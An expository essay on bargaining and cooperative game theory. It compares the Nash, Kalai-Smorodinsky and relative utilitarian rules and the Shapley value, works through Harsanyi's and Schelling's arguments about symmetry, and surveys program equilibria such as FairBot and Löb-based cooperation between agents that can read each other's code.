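(*f*₁ − *s*₁)/(*a*₁ − *s*₁) = (*f*₂ − *s*₂)/(*a*₂ − *s*₂)

Ann's largest possible gain is 100 and Bo's is 10. Setting *x*/100 equal to √(100 − *x*)/10 and writing *t* for *x*/100 gives *t*² + *t* − 1 = 0, so *t* is about 0.618. Ann gets 61.8 coins and Bo 38.2.

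The proof starts from a smaller symmetric problem, whereas Nash's starts from a larger one. Both utilities are first scaled to run from 0 to 1. If Ann and Bo could only choose the split worth 0.618 to each, give everything to one of them, walk away, or draw lots among these options, the problem would be symmetric, so each would get 0.618. Adding the other splits leaves both maximums at 1, so by monotonicity neither agent can end up with less than 0.618. No split gives one of them more than that without giving the other less, so each still gets 0.618.

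With the sealed bags, this rule gives each agent 58.6% of the maximum, through a lottery in which they usually take one bag each but Ann sometimes takes both. Opening the bags raises the figure to 61.8%, so both gain. But no rule can satisfy both independence and monotonicity along with the three axioms that the two rules share. Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* explains that, given those three axioms, only Nash's rule satisfies independence and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's satisfies monotonicity.

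### Four ways to split the coins

Another rule, the relative utilitarian rule, scales each agent's utility to run from 0 at disagreement to 1 at its best outcome, then chooses the agreement with the largest sum. Peitler (2023) defends this rule in *Rational Bargaining*. In the 100-coin example, the sum is *t* + √(1 − *t*). It is largest when √(1 − *t*) = 1/2, so Ann gets 75 coins and Bo gets 25.

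The simplest proposal is to ignore utilities and give each of them 50 coins. The table compares all four rules. Its third column shows what happens if Ann may take at most 80 coins. None of the four original splits gives her more than that.

| Rule | Ann's coins | Ann's coins if she may take at most 80 | Axiom the rule breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal money | 50 | 50 | Only utilities matter |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8 | 54.2 | Independence |
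| Nash | 66.7 | 66.7 | Monotonicity |
| Relative utilitarian | 75 | 80 | Independence and monotonicity |

The limit lowers Ann's maximum and so lowers her share under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. Under the relative utilitarian rule, it raises her share, because each of her coins is now a larger fraction of her maximum and so counts for more in the sum. Peitler accepts a weaker version of independence, which applies only when removing options leaves each agent's maximum unchanged. The relative utilitarian rule also fails monotonicity, because it gives Ann and Bo one sealed bag each but cuts Bo's share to 25 coins once they open the bags.

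Equal money violates welfarism, an assumption that comes before any of the numbered axioms. Under welfarism, which Nash's framework assumes, two problems with the same utility pairs and the same disagreement point are the same problem, whatever the agents are dividing. Kıbrıs notes that critics have objected to this assumption. Suppose instead that Bo values coins linearly, but a fee leaves him only the square root of the number Ann gives up. The utility pairs are the same as in the original example, so the other three rules give Ann the same number of coins as before. Equal money now gives them about 9.5 coins each.

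All the disagreement comes from Bo's dislike of risk. If he valued coins linearly and there were no fee, the first three rules would give each person 50 coins, and the relative utilitarian rule would rank all splits equally. As things stand, Ann would prefer the axioms behind the last row of the table, and Bo would prefer those behind the first. Each can defend the preferred axioms as reasonable, so the two can easily end up arguing about axioms instead of coins.

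### The Shapley value

In these two-person problems, nothing happens unless both agents agree. In larger groups, some members can often go ahead without the rest, so a fair division may have to reflect what each smaller group could earn on its own. The best-known rule for this is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. It applies when utility is transferable, so that a single number *v*(*C*) can describe what a group *C* is worth.

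De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, use the example of three musicians who can perform as a trio or a duo but not alone. The trio would earn $900. The first and second musicians would earn $800 as a duo, the first and third $600, and the second and third $400. The Shapley value pays each musician the amount she adds to the group's earnings when she joins, averaged over all six orders in which the three could join one at a time.

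| Order of joining | First adds | Second adds | Third adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 800 | 100 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 300 | 600 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 800 | 0 | 100 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 500 | 0 | 400 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 600 | 300 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 500 | 400 | 0 |
| Average | 400 | 300 | 200 |

In general, with *n* players, player *i* gets the sum, over all groups *C* that don't include *i*, of

[|*C*|! (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*C* with *i*) − *v*(*C*)]

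where |*C*| is the number of players in *C*. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *C* arrive before *i*.

Four axioms lead to this formula. Efficiency requires the payments to add up to what the whole group is worth. Symmetry requires equal payments for two players who would add the same amount to every group containing neither of them. The dummy axiom gives nothing to a player who adds nothing to any group. Additivity requires each player's payment for two games combined to equal the sum of their payments for the separate games.

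Kandasamy's proof that no other rule satisfies all four axioms uses very simple games as building blocks. In each one, a group is worth a fixed amount if it contains every member of a particular team, and nothing otherwise. The dummy axiom gives outsiders nothing, and symmetry and efficiency divide the amount equally within the team. Any game is a sum of these simple games, some possibly with negative amounts, so additivity determines the division in every game.

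The musicians' game breaks up into $800 that requires the first and second musicians, $600 that requires the first and third, $400 that requires the second and third, and a correction of −$900 that requires all three. Splitting each amount equally among the musicians it requires gives the first musician 400 + 300 − 300 = $400, as before. This calculation uses only the axioms and does not consider the orders in which the musicians could join.

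### Dividing a black hole

Many people would find it more natural to divide the gains in proportion to contributions. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who took part in online discussions of decision theory, gave an example in which the two methods agree. A very advanced civilisation might use a black hole to get rid of waste entropy. The hole's capacity grows with the square of its mass, so the owners of matter get the most capacity by pooling it in one hole, and they must then decide how to divide that capacity.

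Suppose Alice has 3 units of mass and Bob has 2, and their combined capacity is 25. If Alice goes first, she adds 9 and Bob adds 16. If Bob goes first, he adds 4 and Alice adds 21. Their Shapley values are the averages of what each adds, 15 for Alice and 10 for Bob, which are proportional to their masses.

This agreement depends on capacity growing with the square of the mass. If it grew with the cube, the total would be 125. Alice would add 27 and Bob 98 if she joined first, or 117 and 8 if he did. Their Shapley values would then be 72 and 53, while proportional shares would be 75 and 50. The two methods agree for all masses only when the value of a total mass *x* has the form *bx* + *cx*².

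Both methods have some merit for the cube. Alice could get 27 alone and Bob 8, so under the Shapley value each gains 45 by cooperating. Under proportional division Alice gains 48 and Bob 42. But players can manipulate the Shapley value by transferring matter. Suppose Alice has 4 units and Bob has 2, for a total of 216. Alice's Shapley value is 136. If she first gives half her matter to a friend, Eve, each of the three gets 72. Alice and Eve then have 144 between them, at Bob's expense. Proportional division gives them 144 whether or not Alice shares her matter, so she gains nothing by sharing it.

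Proportional division needs a common measure of contribution. Mass provides one here, but the musicians have no such measure. The Shapley value needs only the worth of each group.

### Commands or predictions

According to Kıbrıs, a bargaining rule can be a prediction of what the parties will agree on or a recommendation like an arbitrator's. Nash intended his rule as a prediction. Kalai and Smorodinsky also say that their axioms "describe the behavior of players".

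The Shapley value more often serves as a recommendation. In *Cooperative Games*, Serrano (2007) presents it as a good answer to what people ought to get, because it pays more to those who contribute more to their groups. But two other descriptions sound more like estimates than recommendations. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) calls it an unbiased measure of what a player can expect to be worth to a randomly formed coalition, and in *Shapley Value*, Hart (2008) calls it an evaluation of a player's prospects.

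Some axioms make much more sense on one reading than on the other. Peitler imagines an arbitrator who must give an indivisible item to one of two people. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both require her to toss a coin. But someone whose preferences over gambles are consistent can't strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. Peitler concludes that neither rule is rational, and he proposes an axiom under which allowing lotteries never lets the group improve on its best definite outcome. He thinks fairness may only require the arbitrator to give both people equal consideration. He suspects that the coin appeals to us for other reasons, such as that it is an obvious way to break a tie and that it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend.

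That is a reasonable argument about arbitrators, but I doubt it applies to bargainers.

Two people who can each block the deal have no joint preferences that need to be consistent. Neither has a reason to let the other take the item without giving something in return, and both prefer the toss to having no deal.

Monotonicity has the reverse problem. Bo's share drops when the bags are opened, and an arbitrator might well take his complaint seriously. But Ann wants only coins, so she needs another reason to care, such as a credible threat from Bo to refuse the deal. Pareto optimality and scale invariance are easier to defend as predictions. Self-interested agents have a motive to use up all the gains, though Kıbrıs notes that some theorists question whether they always will. Agents who don't care about each other also have little use for comparing their utilities. Additivity is harder to defend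 because, although the proof relies on it, a bargainer has no obvious reason to treat two deals with the same partners as separate.

The designer of a shared procedure could write Nash's axioms into it. Ann and Bo would settle on 66.7 coins at once, but the axioms would serve as their arbiter. Nash later tried to derive his solution from a model of the bargaining process.

### What uninvolved people choose

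If the axioms are standards for an arbitrator, we can check them against the choices of people in that role. De Clippel and Rozen recruited 286 people to divide money among three recipients. The deciders earned the same amount whatever they chose. Each saw seven games, which listed what every pair of recipients and all three together were worth. A single recipient was always worth nothing.

The experiment had three versions. In the first, recipients answered trivia questions to earn objects such as a bicycle frame or a left shoe, which were worth money only in matching combinations. In the second, the experimenters handed out the same objects at random. The third used the hypothetical musicians, with amounts ten times as large. In the first two versions, the experimenters paid the recipients according to one randomly chosen decision.

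One game directly tested the dummy axiom. The first two recipients were worth $60 together, and the third added nothing to any group. The table shows the average payments, with the musicians' amounts divided by ten.

| | First recipient | Second recipient | Third recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Objects earned in a quiz | $24.30 | $24.36 | $11.34 |
| Objects handed out at random | $22.94 | $24.06 | $13.00 |
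| Musicians | $24.85 | $25.61 | $9.54 |
| Shapley value | $30.00 | $30.00 | $0.00 |

The deciders clearly broke the dummy axiom, but on average they respected symmetry and came close to additivity. They also paid recipients more when a group containing them became more valuable. De Clippel and Rozen prove that for three-player games like these, any rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and additivity must be a weighted mixture of equal division and the Shapley value. The averages fit such a mixture very well. The weight on the Shapley value was 0.37 in both the quiz and the random version, and 0.61 for the musicians. Whether the recipients had earned their objects apparently made no difference, perhaps because the deciders knew so little about the quiz.

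Deciders disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. In the first version of the paper, which covers only the quiz, de Clippel and Rozen (2013) report that 27 of 84 deciders divided the money equally in every game where the total was divisible by three. In the game with the dummy player, 41% of the choices were equal splits.

The result for additivity also seems to depend on the games. In *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, D'Eon and Larson (2020) ran two similar experiments online, with 75 and 74 participants left after they removed careless answers. Participants divided 60 pieces of gold among three characters in a video game, who could now also earn gold alone. They paid close attention to these solo earnings. In one game, the first two characters could each earn 10 alone and the third could earn nothing. The first was much more valuable as a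 partner, so the Shapley values were 30, 15 and 15, but most participants chose something between an equal split and 30, 30 and 0.

Additivity did not hold in these experiments. D'Eon and Larson changed the solo earnings in ways that should not affect the division under that axiom, but participants kept the division the same in only 58% of comparisons. Most of these unchanged divisions came from people who always divided equally. Only 11% of divisions followed the dummy axiom by giving nothing to a character who contributed nothing.

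Symmetry matched people's choices much better. In d'Eon and Larson's games with two interchangeable characters, 87% of divisions gave the two characters equal amounts. In de Clippel and Rozen's fully symmetric game, all but 12 of the 286 deciders either split the money equally or chose not to answer.

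## Whether equal rationality implies equal shares

The symmetry axiom gives equal utility to bargainers in mirror-image positions. It is the axiom people obey most closely when they divide rewards, and it also seems the most likely to follow from a shared procedure without an arbiter. If two bargainers in such positions also reason in exactly the same way, it is hard to see why one should end up with more.

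Nash had justified symmetry by assuming equal bargaining skill. John Harsanyi, an economist who developed Nash's theory, tried to base symmetry on rationality instead. In his 1956 paper, he argues that two parties in a completely symmetric situation will share the gain equally, because neither would offer better terms than the other would offer in return. His example is two firms that share a market and have the same costs, size, capital and even personalities. He says everybody would expect them to agree on equal profits.

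Harsanyi (1957), in *Bargaining in Ignorance of the Opponents' Utility Function*, argues that if both sides are rational, neither expects the other "to grant him larger concessions" than he would make in the other's place. Suppose Ann bargains over 100 coins with someone exactly like her and hopes to get 80. She must then expect her opponent to settle for 20. But she wouldn't settle for 20 in his position, and he is as rational as she is, so she has no reason to expect him to.

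Harsanyi later generalized the idea. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, recounts that Harsanyi (1961), in *On the rationality postulates underlying the theory of cooperative games*, wanted rational behaviour to depend only on a game's payoffs and not on its surroundings. Harsanyi (1962), in *Rationality Postulates for Bargaining Solutions in Cooperative and in Non-Cooperative Games*, holds that a few rationality postulates, some of them about what rational players can consistently expect of each other, give a definite solution to every known class of games.

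### Eighty dollars and twenty

The weak point is the claim that Ann wouldn't settle for 20 in her opponent's position. In *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling denied that rationality alone could establish this claim. He repeats the argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with an example in which A and B can divide $100 as soon as they agree how. Both value dollars linearly, and they quickly agree on $80 for A and $20 for B.

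It is hard to say what B did wrong. He expected A to demand $80. He knew that A expected to get it, and that A knew B would accept $20. All these expectations were correct. We may not understand how A and B came to share them, but Schelling thinks "the feat claims admiration as much as contempt". If B had insisted on $50 while A demanded $80, at least one of them would have been mistaken, but we couldn't tell which without first assuming that an equal split is the rational one.

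A and B could have formed their expectations in many ways. A sign on the blackboard might have read "A $80, B $20", or a bulletin might have reported that two earlier players, A′ and B′, had split the money that way. Any grounds are enough if each player confidently expects the other to rely on them. Like Harsanyi, Schelling is willing to suppose that rational players can recognise one outcome as the one their situation indicates, but he denies that it has to be the symmetric one.

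He also explains why people so often choose equal division. There are 9,999 ways to divide $100 in whole cents that give both players something. Two people choosing separately would almost never match by luck, so they need a clue that both will notice. Equal division is an excellent clue, and in a game with no context it may be the only one. If the players also see a sign or a precedent, they could use that instead, and which clue people follow is an empirical question.

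Schelling suspects that Nash's solution appeals to theorists for the same reason, since it singles out one point for people who badly need one. But the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite had devised a different mathematical solution, so even mathematicians may not agree on which point stands out. Ann and Bo have the same problem with the four rules for splitting their coins. Myerson recounts that Schelling also replied that any theorist could regard a favourite selection rule as self-enforcing, because it would be if everyone accepted it. Myerson adds that a theorist who tries to get people to follow such a rule acts rather like a political leader.

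According to Innocenti's *Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory* (2005), only Harsanyi's approach was fully developed later. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten spent years looking for a rule that would select one equilibrium in every game from its payoffs alone, and published their answer in 1988. Still, Myerson finds the first sign of Harsanyi's interest in non-cooperative games in a 1961 footnote replying to Schelling.

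### Bargaining without moves

Schelling also objected to the kind of game that the theorists were studying. They assumed that both bargainers have exactly the same opportunities to speak, make offers and refuse them. He worked out what would happen if this were literally true:

1. A bell ends the bargaining at midnight. Each player keeps a current offer on a board, and they get the money only if the two offers are compatible when the bell rings.
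2. Changing an offer takes some time, so there is a last moment at which a player can begin to change it. By assumption, this moment is the same for both.
3. Each player therefore makes a final offer without seeing the other's.
4. Either player can refuse every earlier proposal and wait for this last moment. If both can predict how the silent final round will end, and it wastes nothing, neither will accept less beforehand.

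The hours of discussion then make no difference, and the players don't need to arrive until 11:59. Schelling compares this to a foot race for $100 in which everyone runs at the same speed. Every race is a tie, so the rule for ties determines who gets the money, and nobody has a reason to run.

Real bargainers can do things that change each other's options. Suppose the room has a turnstile that lets people out but not back in. A player who posts a demand for $80 and walks out has made a final offer, and the other player can take $20 or nothing. Or suppose the players must divide 100 separate objects and agree on who gets each one. One of them lists 80 objects she wants, and the other refuses. If time runs out and they have to write down their choices separately, her list is the only complete proposal that both have seen. He may have to accept it, because they have little chance of both writing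 down the same alternative.

These tactics favour whoever can use them first. Tossing a coin to decide who stands nearer the turnstile would give both players the same chances, but their shares would still be unequal. Schelling wants theorists to treat symmetry as one possibility among others, not to assume asymmetry instead.

At one point he mocks perfect symmetry by imagining that a player who opened his mouth to drown out the other would always find the other's mouth open too. This fairly describes two copies of the same program, though it would be absurd for people.

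### Two copies and 100 coins

If an exact copy of Ann takes Bo's place, both agents value coins linearly. They play the game of secret claims, in which both get nothing if their claims total more than 100. The copies receive the same inputs and don't randomise.

1. Both copies make the same claim, *x*.
2. Each gets *x* coins if *x* is 50 or less, and nothing if it is more.
3. Each copy can work this out, so it maximises its own coins by claiming 50.

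Randomising wouldn't help. If the copies draw their claims separately from the same distribution, they have equal expected shares, and these can't add up to more than 100.

The program that both copies run gives no weight to fairness and contains no axiom. The copies make equal claims because they run the same code on the same inputs, and maximising makes those claims as large as they can usefully be. Both parts are necessary. Without maximising, for example, two copies of a program that always claims 60 would also get equal shares, but each would get nothing.

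Schelling's argument doesn't affect this result. His A and B can settle on 80 and 20 because they can act differently. The copies always act alike, so they don't need to show that an unequal split would be irrational. They don't need a clue either, since each knows that the other will claim whatever it claims. Once a copy expects the other to claim 50, its best reply is also 50, so even a causal decision theorist would have no reason to depart from the agreement.

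If the copies get one more input, so that one copy reads "A" and the other reads "B", they can follow the sign on the blackboard, which was useless when they didn't know which letter applied to them. "Claim 80 if you are A and 20 if you are B" is a policy that the same code can carry out, and neither copy gains by departing from it alone. The same is true if A and B each claim 50, or if A claims 20 and B claims 80. Of these three policies, copy A prefers the first and copy B prefers the last, so running the same code no longer determines what they should do.

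Anything that distinguishes the copies can serve as a label, such as a serial number, a seat on the left, a clock that started a second earlier or a private random number. Two copies at equal distances from Schelling's turnstile would reach it together, but a slight delay to one would let the other leave first.

A designer could make the program discard all such information. The copies would then claim 50 each again, but the designer would have written into the code Harsanyi's postulate that only payoffs matter. Copies with labels could also have sustained a split of 80 and 20, so for them this postulate is an arbiter.

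### What an adviser can tell apart

It can be hard to tell whether two positions are the same. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, approach the problem by imagining players who each ask a consultant how to play an unfamiliar game. A consultant writes the game down as a table and calls the client "player 1". The opponent's consultant probably does the same, so advice for "player 1" is useless. The names of the actions are just as arbitrary, so sound advice can rely only on differences that every consultant can see.

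The paper requires such advice to be a Nash equilibrium, to give equal probability to actions that nobody can tell apart, and to treat players alike if nobody can tell them apart. Every finite game has at least one equilibrium that meets all three conditions.

In one example, four players sit around a table with four identical objects on it. If they all choose the same object, they get $12 each, and otherwise they get nothing. The consultants can only tell them to choose at random, which succeeds one time in 64. If one object looks different from the rest, the players can all choose it. If two look one way and two another, their appearance helps only if the players already agree on which kind comes first.

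Payoffs can act as labels too. Suppose there are two players, and matching on one of the four objects pays them $5 each, while matching on any of the others pays $12 each. If both choose at random among the three better objects, they match a third of the time, which is worth $4 each on average. They do better by both choosing the $5 object, because it is the only one that both can identify.

Two actions that look interchangeable may be distinguishable by payoffs elsewhere in the game. In one of the paper's games, the first player has two actions that each pay both players $10 if the second player picks the matching one of two replies, and nothing otherwise. A third action pays $6 with one reply and $7 with the other. This difference distinguishes the two replies, and therefore also the two actions they match.

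Adding labels never rules out advice that was acceptable before, and it often makes new advice acceptable. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics conclude that players need a further norm to choose among the equilibria, such as picking the one that is best for everyone, if it exists. Labeling the two copies "A" and "B" makes new advice acceptable in the same way, but no division of the 100 coins is best for both copies, so that norm doesn't select one.

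Even without labels, the three conditions don't guarantee a good result. In the game of secret claims, it is an equilibrium for both players to claim 100, and this treats them alike, but both get nothing. The copies avoid this outcome only because each compares what they would get from every claim they might both make.

### When equal treatment wastes the gain

The coins are easy to share equally because they can be divided. Myerson describes a game in which two players each decide whether to claim an asset worth 99. If only one claims it, that player gets it. If both claim it, they fight and lose 1 each. If neither does, they get nothing.

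| How the players choose | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|
| One always claims and the other always defers | 99 and 0 |
| Each claims 99% of the time | 0 and 0 |
| Each claims 49.5% of the time | 24.5 and 24.5 |
| A shared coin decides who claims | 49.5 and 49.5 |

The second row is the only equilibrium of the original game that treats the players alike, and it destroys the asset's whole value. The third row is the best two copies can do without a label or a shared coin. It isn't an equilibrium, because a player who could change only her own choice would claim every time. The copies can therefore reach it only by reasoning as Hofstadter recommends.

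Myerson interprets the first row as ownership. If both players believe that the asset belongs to one of them, the other does best to defer, even without caring about justice, because a contested claim loses 1. With this belief as a label, the players keep the full 99 but divide it very unequally.

Schelling had made a similar point about a symmetric game in a textbook by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. The game's two good equilibria favoured different players, and Luce and Raiffa thought both players seemed bound to lose, since any argument one had for insisting on his favourite was also available to the other. Schelling replied that a rational player can accept the smaller share if a clue points that way, because both players would do worse without a clue.

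### Justice as a bargain

This dispute matters especially to contractarian philosophers, who try to derive justice from a bargain among rational people. If they need symmetry to make the bargain impartial, they have to show that symmetry follows from rationality. *Uniqueness and Symmetry in Bargaining Theories of Justice* (Thrasher, 2013) argues that it is instead a substantive constraint on the bargain, and that relying on it fatally undermines both the theories based on Nash's solution and David Gauthier's theory.

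Thoma (2015), in *Bargaining and the impartiality of the social contract*, defends the contractarians with a new derivation of symmetry that uses no moral assumptions. She describes what bargainers must believe once they have agreed, but leaves open how their beliefs come to match. She acknowledges that she hasn't shown that their beliefs could match on only one division. Schelling's A and B illustrate this difficulty, since their beliefs match on a division of 80 and 20.

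Thrasher's conclusion seems right for people, who always have names, histories and different positions. Two copies with no labels are an exception, because equal division between them requires only that their code and inputs be identical.

### Positions that differ

Even for copies, the result applies only when their positions mirror each other. Suppose the second agent's utility is the number of its coins raised to the power 0.99, which is almost linear. The copies now have different inputs and can make different claims, so symmetry doesn't require an almost equal division, or any other particular division. Nash's rule gives the first agent 50.25 coins, but deriving that division also requires his other axioms.

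Scale invariance lets symmetry apply a little more widely. The employer and the worker have different disagreement points, $20 and $10. If each counts only what she gains above her own disagreement point, their positions become interchangeable, and symmetry gives each half of the $70 gain.

No such adjustment works for Ann and the original Bo, whose utility is the square root of his coins. If both utilities run from 0 to 1, an equal split of the coins is worth 0.5 to Ann and 0.71 to Bo. Giving Bo a utility of 0.5 takes 25 coins and leaves Ann 75, worth 0.75 to her. In a symmetric problem, it would leave her with 0.71. Their positions differ however they measure utility, so reasoning alike doesn't entitle either of them to a particular number of coins.

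## Agreements enforced by readable source code

Even if Ann and Bo agree on a number of coins each, they still have to keep the agreement. People usually rely on a court that punishes cheats, or on a long relationship that a cheat would lose. Agents that can read each other's programs have another option, even if they meet only once.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the others' source code as input and then chooses its player's action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game. As with the policies that respond to similarity, the players can be ordinary causal reasoners, because Ann's choice of program affects what Bo's program does.

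### Cooperating with an exact copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can submit a program with one rule: cooperate if the other program's text is identical to this one, and otherwise defect. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 if only one defects), this program is a best reply to itself:

1. If both players submit it, the texts match. Both programs cooperate and each player gets 3.
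2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, so the opponent's program defects.
3. Against a program that defects, the most a player can get is 1.
4. Since 1 is less than 3, no other program does better.

The program needs its own text for the comparison, and it can reproduce that text itself using a standard programming trick called quining.

This solution is brittle. If Ann adds a comment to her program, she changes its text but not its behaviour, and both players' payoffs drop from 3 to 1. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues recount in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard and McAfee each published a copy-matching program in the 1980s. Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of mathematical logic, so the two programs would have defected against each other.

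Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which exact copies are unlikely. Two charitable funds have $10,000 each. Both value a dollar spent fighting global warming at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units and doesn't care about the other town's streets. If both fight global warming, each fund gets 40,000 units, and if both clean streets, each gets 30,000. A fund that cleans streets while the other fights global warming gets 50,000, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If AI systems manage the funds, each system may contain code specific to its own causes, in which case their source code will never match.

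A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs. But as LaVictoire and colleagues point out, the programmers on both sides would then have to anticipate each other's work.

### Cooperating on proof

Ann cares about how Bo's program behaves, not how he wrote it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

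Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove. The result is not obvious, because each FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Mutual cooperation looks consistent, but so does mutual defection, where neither finds a proof.

His proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 about formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. These systems can express statements about their own proofs, because we can code proofs as numbers. Löb's theorem is that if such a system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. Even a reliable system can therefore prove the quoted sentence only for statements that it can prove anyway.

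Here is the argument for two FairBots, which may have quite different texts:

1. If there is a proof that the second program cooperates, the first cooperates, and vice versa. The system can prove this by going through the code.
2. Any proof that both cooperate can easily be turned into a proof about either one. So the system can prove that if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate.
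3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both cooperate.
4. Each program's search turns up a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) outlines the reasoning behind step 3, which relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Let *L* be the sentence "If *L* has a proof, then both programs cooperate."

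1. Suppose *L* has a proof. By checking that proof, the system can also prove that *L* has one. Together, these two proofs yield a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, they do.
3. So if *L* has a proof, both programs cooperate. But this is *L* itself, so we have just proved *L*.
4. Since *L* has a proof, both programs cooperate.

The system can go through these steps too, and so it arrives at a proof that the programs can find.

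The same reasoning can also produce defection. Critch and colleagues describe a program called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Two CUPODs defect against each other, because a proof that both defect would make both defect, and Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. This happens even though CUPOD cooperates by default and so sounds more generous than FairBot. The outcome depends on whether the programs act on proofs of cooperation or proofs of defection.

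FairBots don't have to be copies of each other to cooperate. LaVictoire and colleagues note that they cooperate even if their programmers used different languages, and in many cases even if the FairBots search for proofs in different formal systems. Both players submitting FairBot is also a program equilibrium, because a player who switches to a program that defects gets 1 instead of 3, and no program can get 4 against FairBot.

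Critch and colleagues also examine a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This is close to the regress that stopped Yudkowsky in 2009, in which each agent wants to cooperate only if the other's cooperation depends on its own. Two such programs nevertheless cooperate with each other, again because of Löb's theorem. In the prisoner's dilemma, this resolves the regress without requiring the agents to be copies. The programmer still has to specify which outcome the program should try to prove. That choice is obvious here only because the game has a single outcome that both players would naturally aim for.

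FairBot fails to maximise its payoff against a program that always cooperates, because it cooperates and earns 3 when defecting would earn 4. Barasz and colleagues correct this with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects before cooperating. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators.

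### Limited computation

FairBot as described may search through infinitely many proofs, but a real program has to end its search. Critch and colleagues study a version that searches only proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if it finds no proof that its opponent cooperates. They call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

Two DUPOCs cooperate whenever *k* is large enough. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what the two would do, around 95% predicted defection. It can seem that the first DUPOC would have to prove that the second proves that the first proves, and so on, and that no proof of limited length could contain all that. But a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which Critch had proved by 2016, gives a fairly short proof that they cooperate. Like *L*, the proof refers to itself, so it doesn't have to spell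 out every level.

The limit on proof length matters when it is small. A CUPOD that checks only proofs of up to ten characters cooperates with a program that always defects, because proving even that simple fact takes more than ten characters. A limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be more than enough.

Time is a bigger problem than length. A program that tries every string in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But the order of the search doesn't affect the theorem, so programmers can have their programs try the most promising proofs first. If the programs try the proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second.

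Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, a case Critch and colleagues had left open. They chose a proof system in which swapping the names "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Swapping them in DUPOC's code turns it into CUPOD, so the two programs' proof searches succeed or fail together, and the programs take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC must defect and CUPOD must cooperate. This result holds for every *k*, and its proof has been checked in the proof assistant Lean.

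Other cases depend on an unsolved problem in logic. Suppose DUPOC's opponent searches for a proof that it is facing CUPOD, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Against DUPOC the search fails, so the opponent cooperates. But to establish this, DUPOC needs a proof that the search fails, and that proof may be longer than any the search considers. Duclaux and colleagues show that if DUPOC could always find such a proof within its limit, the proof system could also prove in about *k* characters that it contains no contradiction of roughly that length. Nobody knows whether it can, so we can't yet say whether DUPOC cooperates with this opponent.

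An agent may also have a program that is too complicated to prove anything about, such as a large neural network. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, see this as a reason to run the opponent's program instead. If two programs simply run each other, neither ever stops. In 2019 Oesterheld solved this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, each starts a chain of simulations that eventually reaches the 1% case and stops, after 100 runs on average. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies that action, so both programs cooperate. A player who submits a program that always defects gets 1.03 on average against Oesterheld's, compared with 3 for cooperating.

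Practical results have been less encouraging than the theorems. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which every program received its opponent's source code. Analysing that code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. The organisers of a later tournament gave the programs a safe way to simulate their opponents instead.

Reading an opponent's program also helps only if it reveals what the program will do. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive partial information about each other. They prove that if each player can change its program's behaviour in any way without changing what the other side observes, the outcomes of pure program equilibria (where players don't randomize over programs) are just the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

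Mutual defection remains possible even with full transparency. Duclaux and colleagues paired eight programs in every combination and found equilibria with full cooperation, partial cooperation and none. They then simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread. Every population with a resolved outcome ended in full cooperation, and the share is 95.9% if the unresolved ones are all counted as failures to reach it. The figures are encouraging, but the game was symmetric, so the populations never had to choose between unequal shares.

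### The folk theorem

Folk theorems in game theory show that players who meet repeatedly can sustain almost any outcome, because they can punish anyone who departs from it. Tennenholtz proved a version for programs that meet once.

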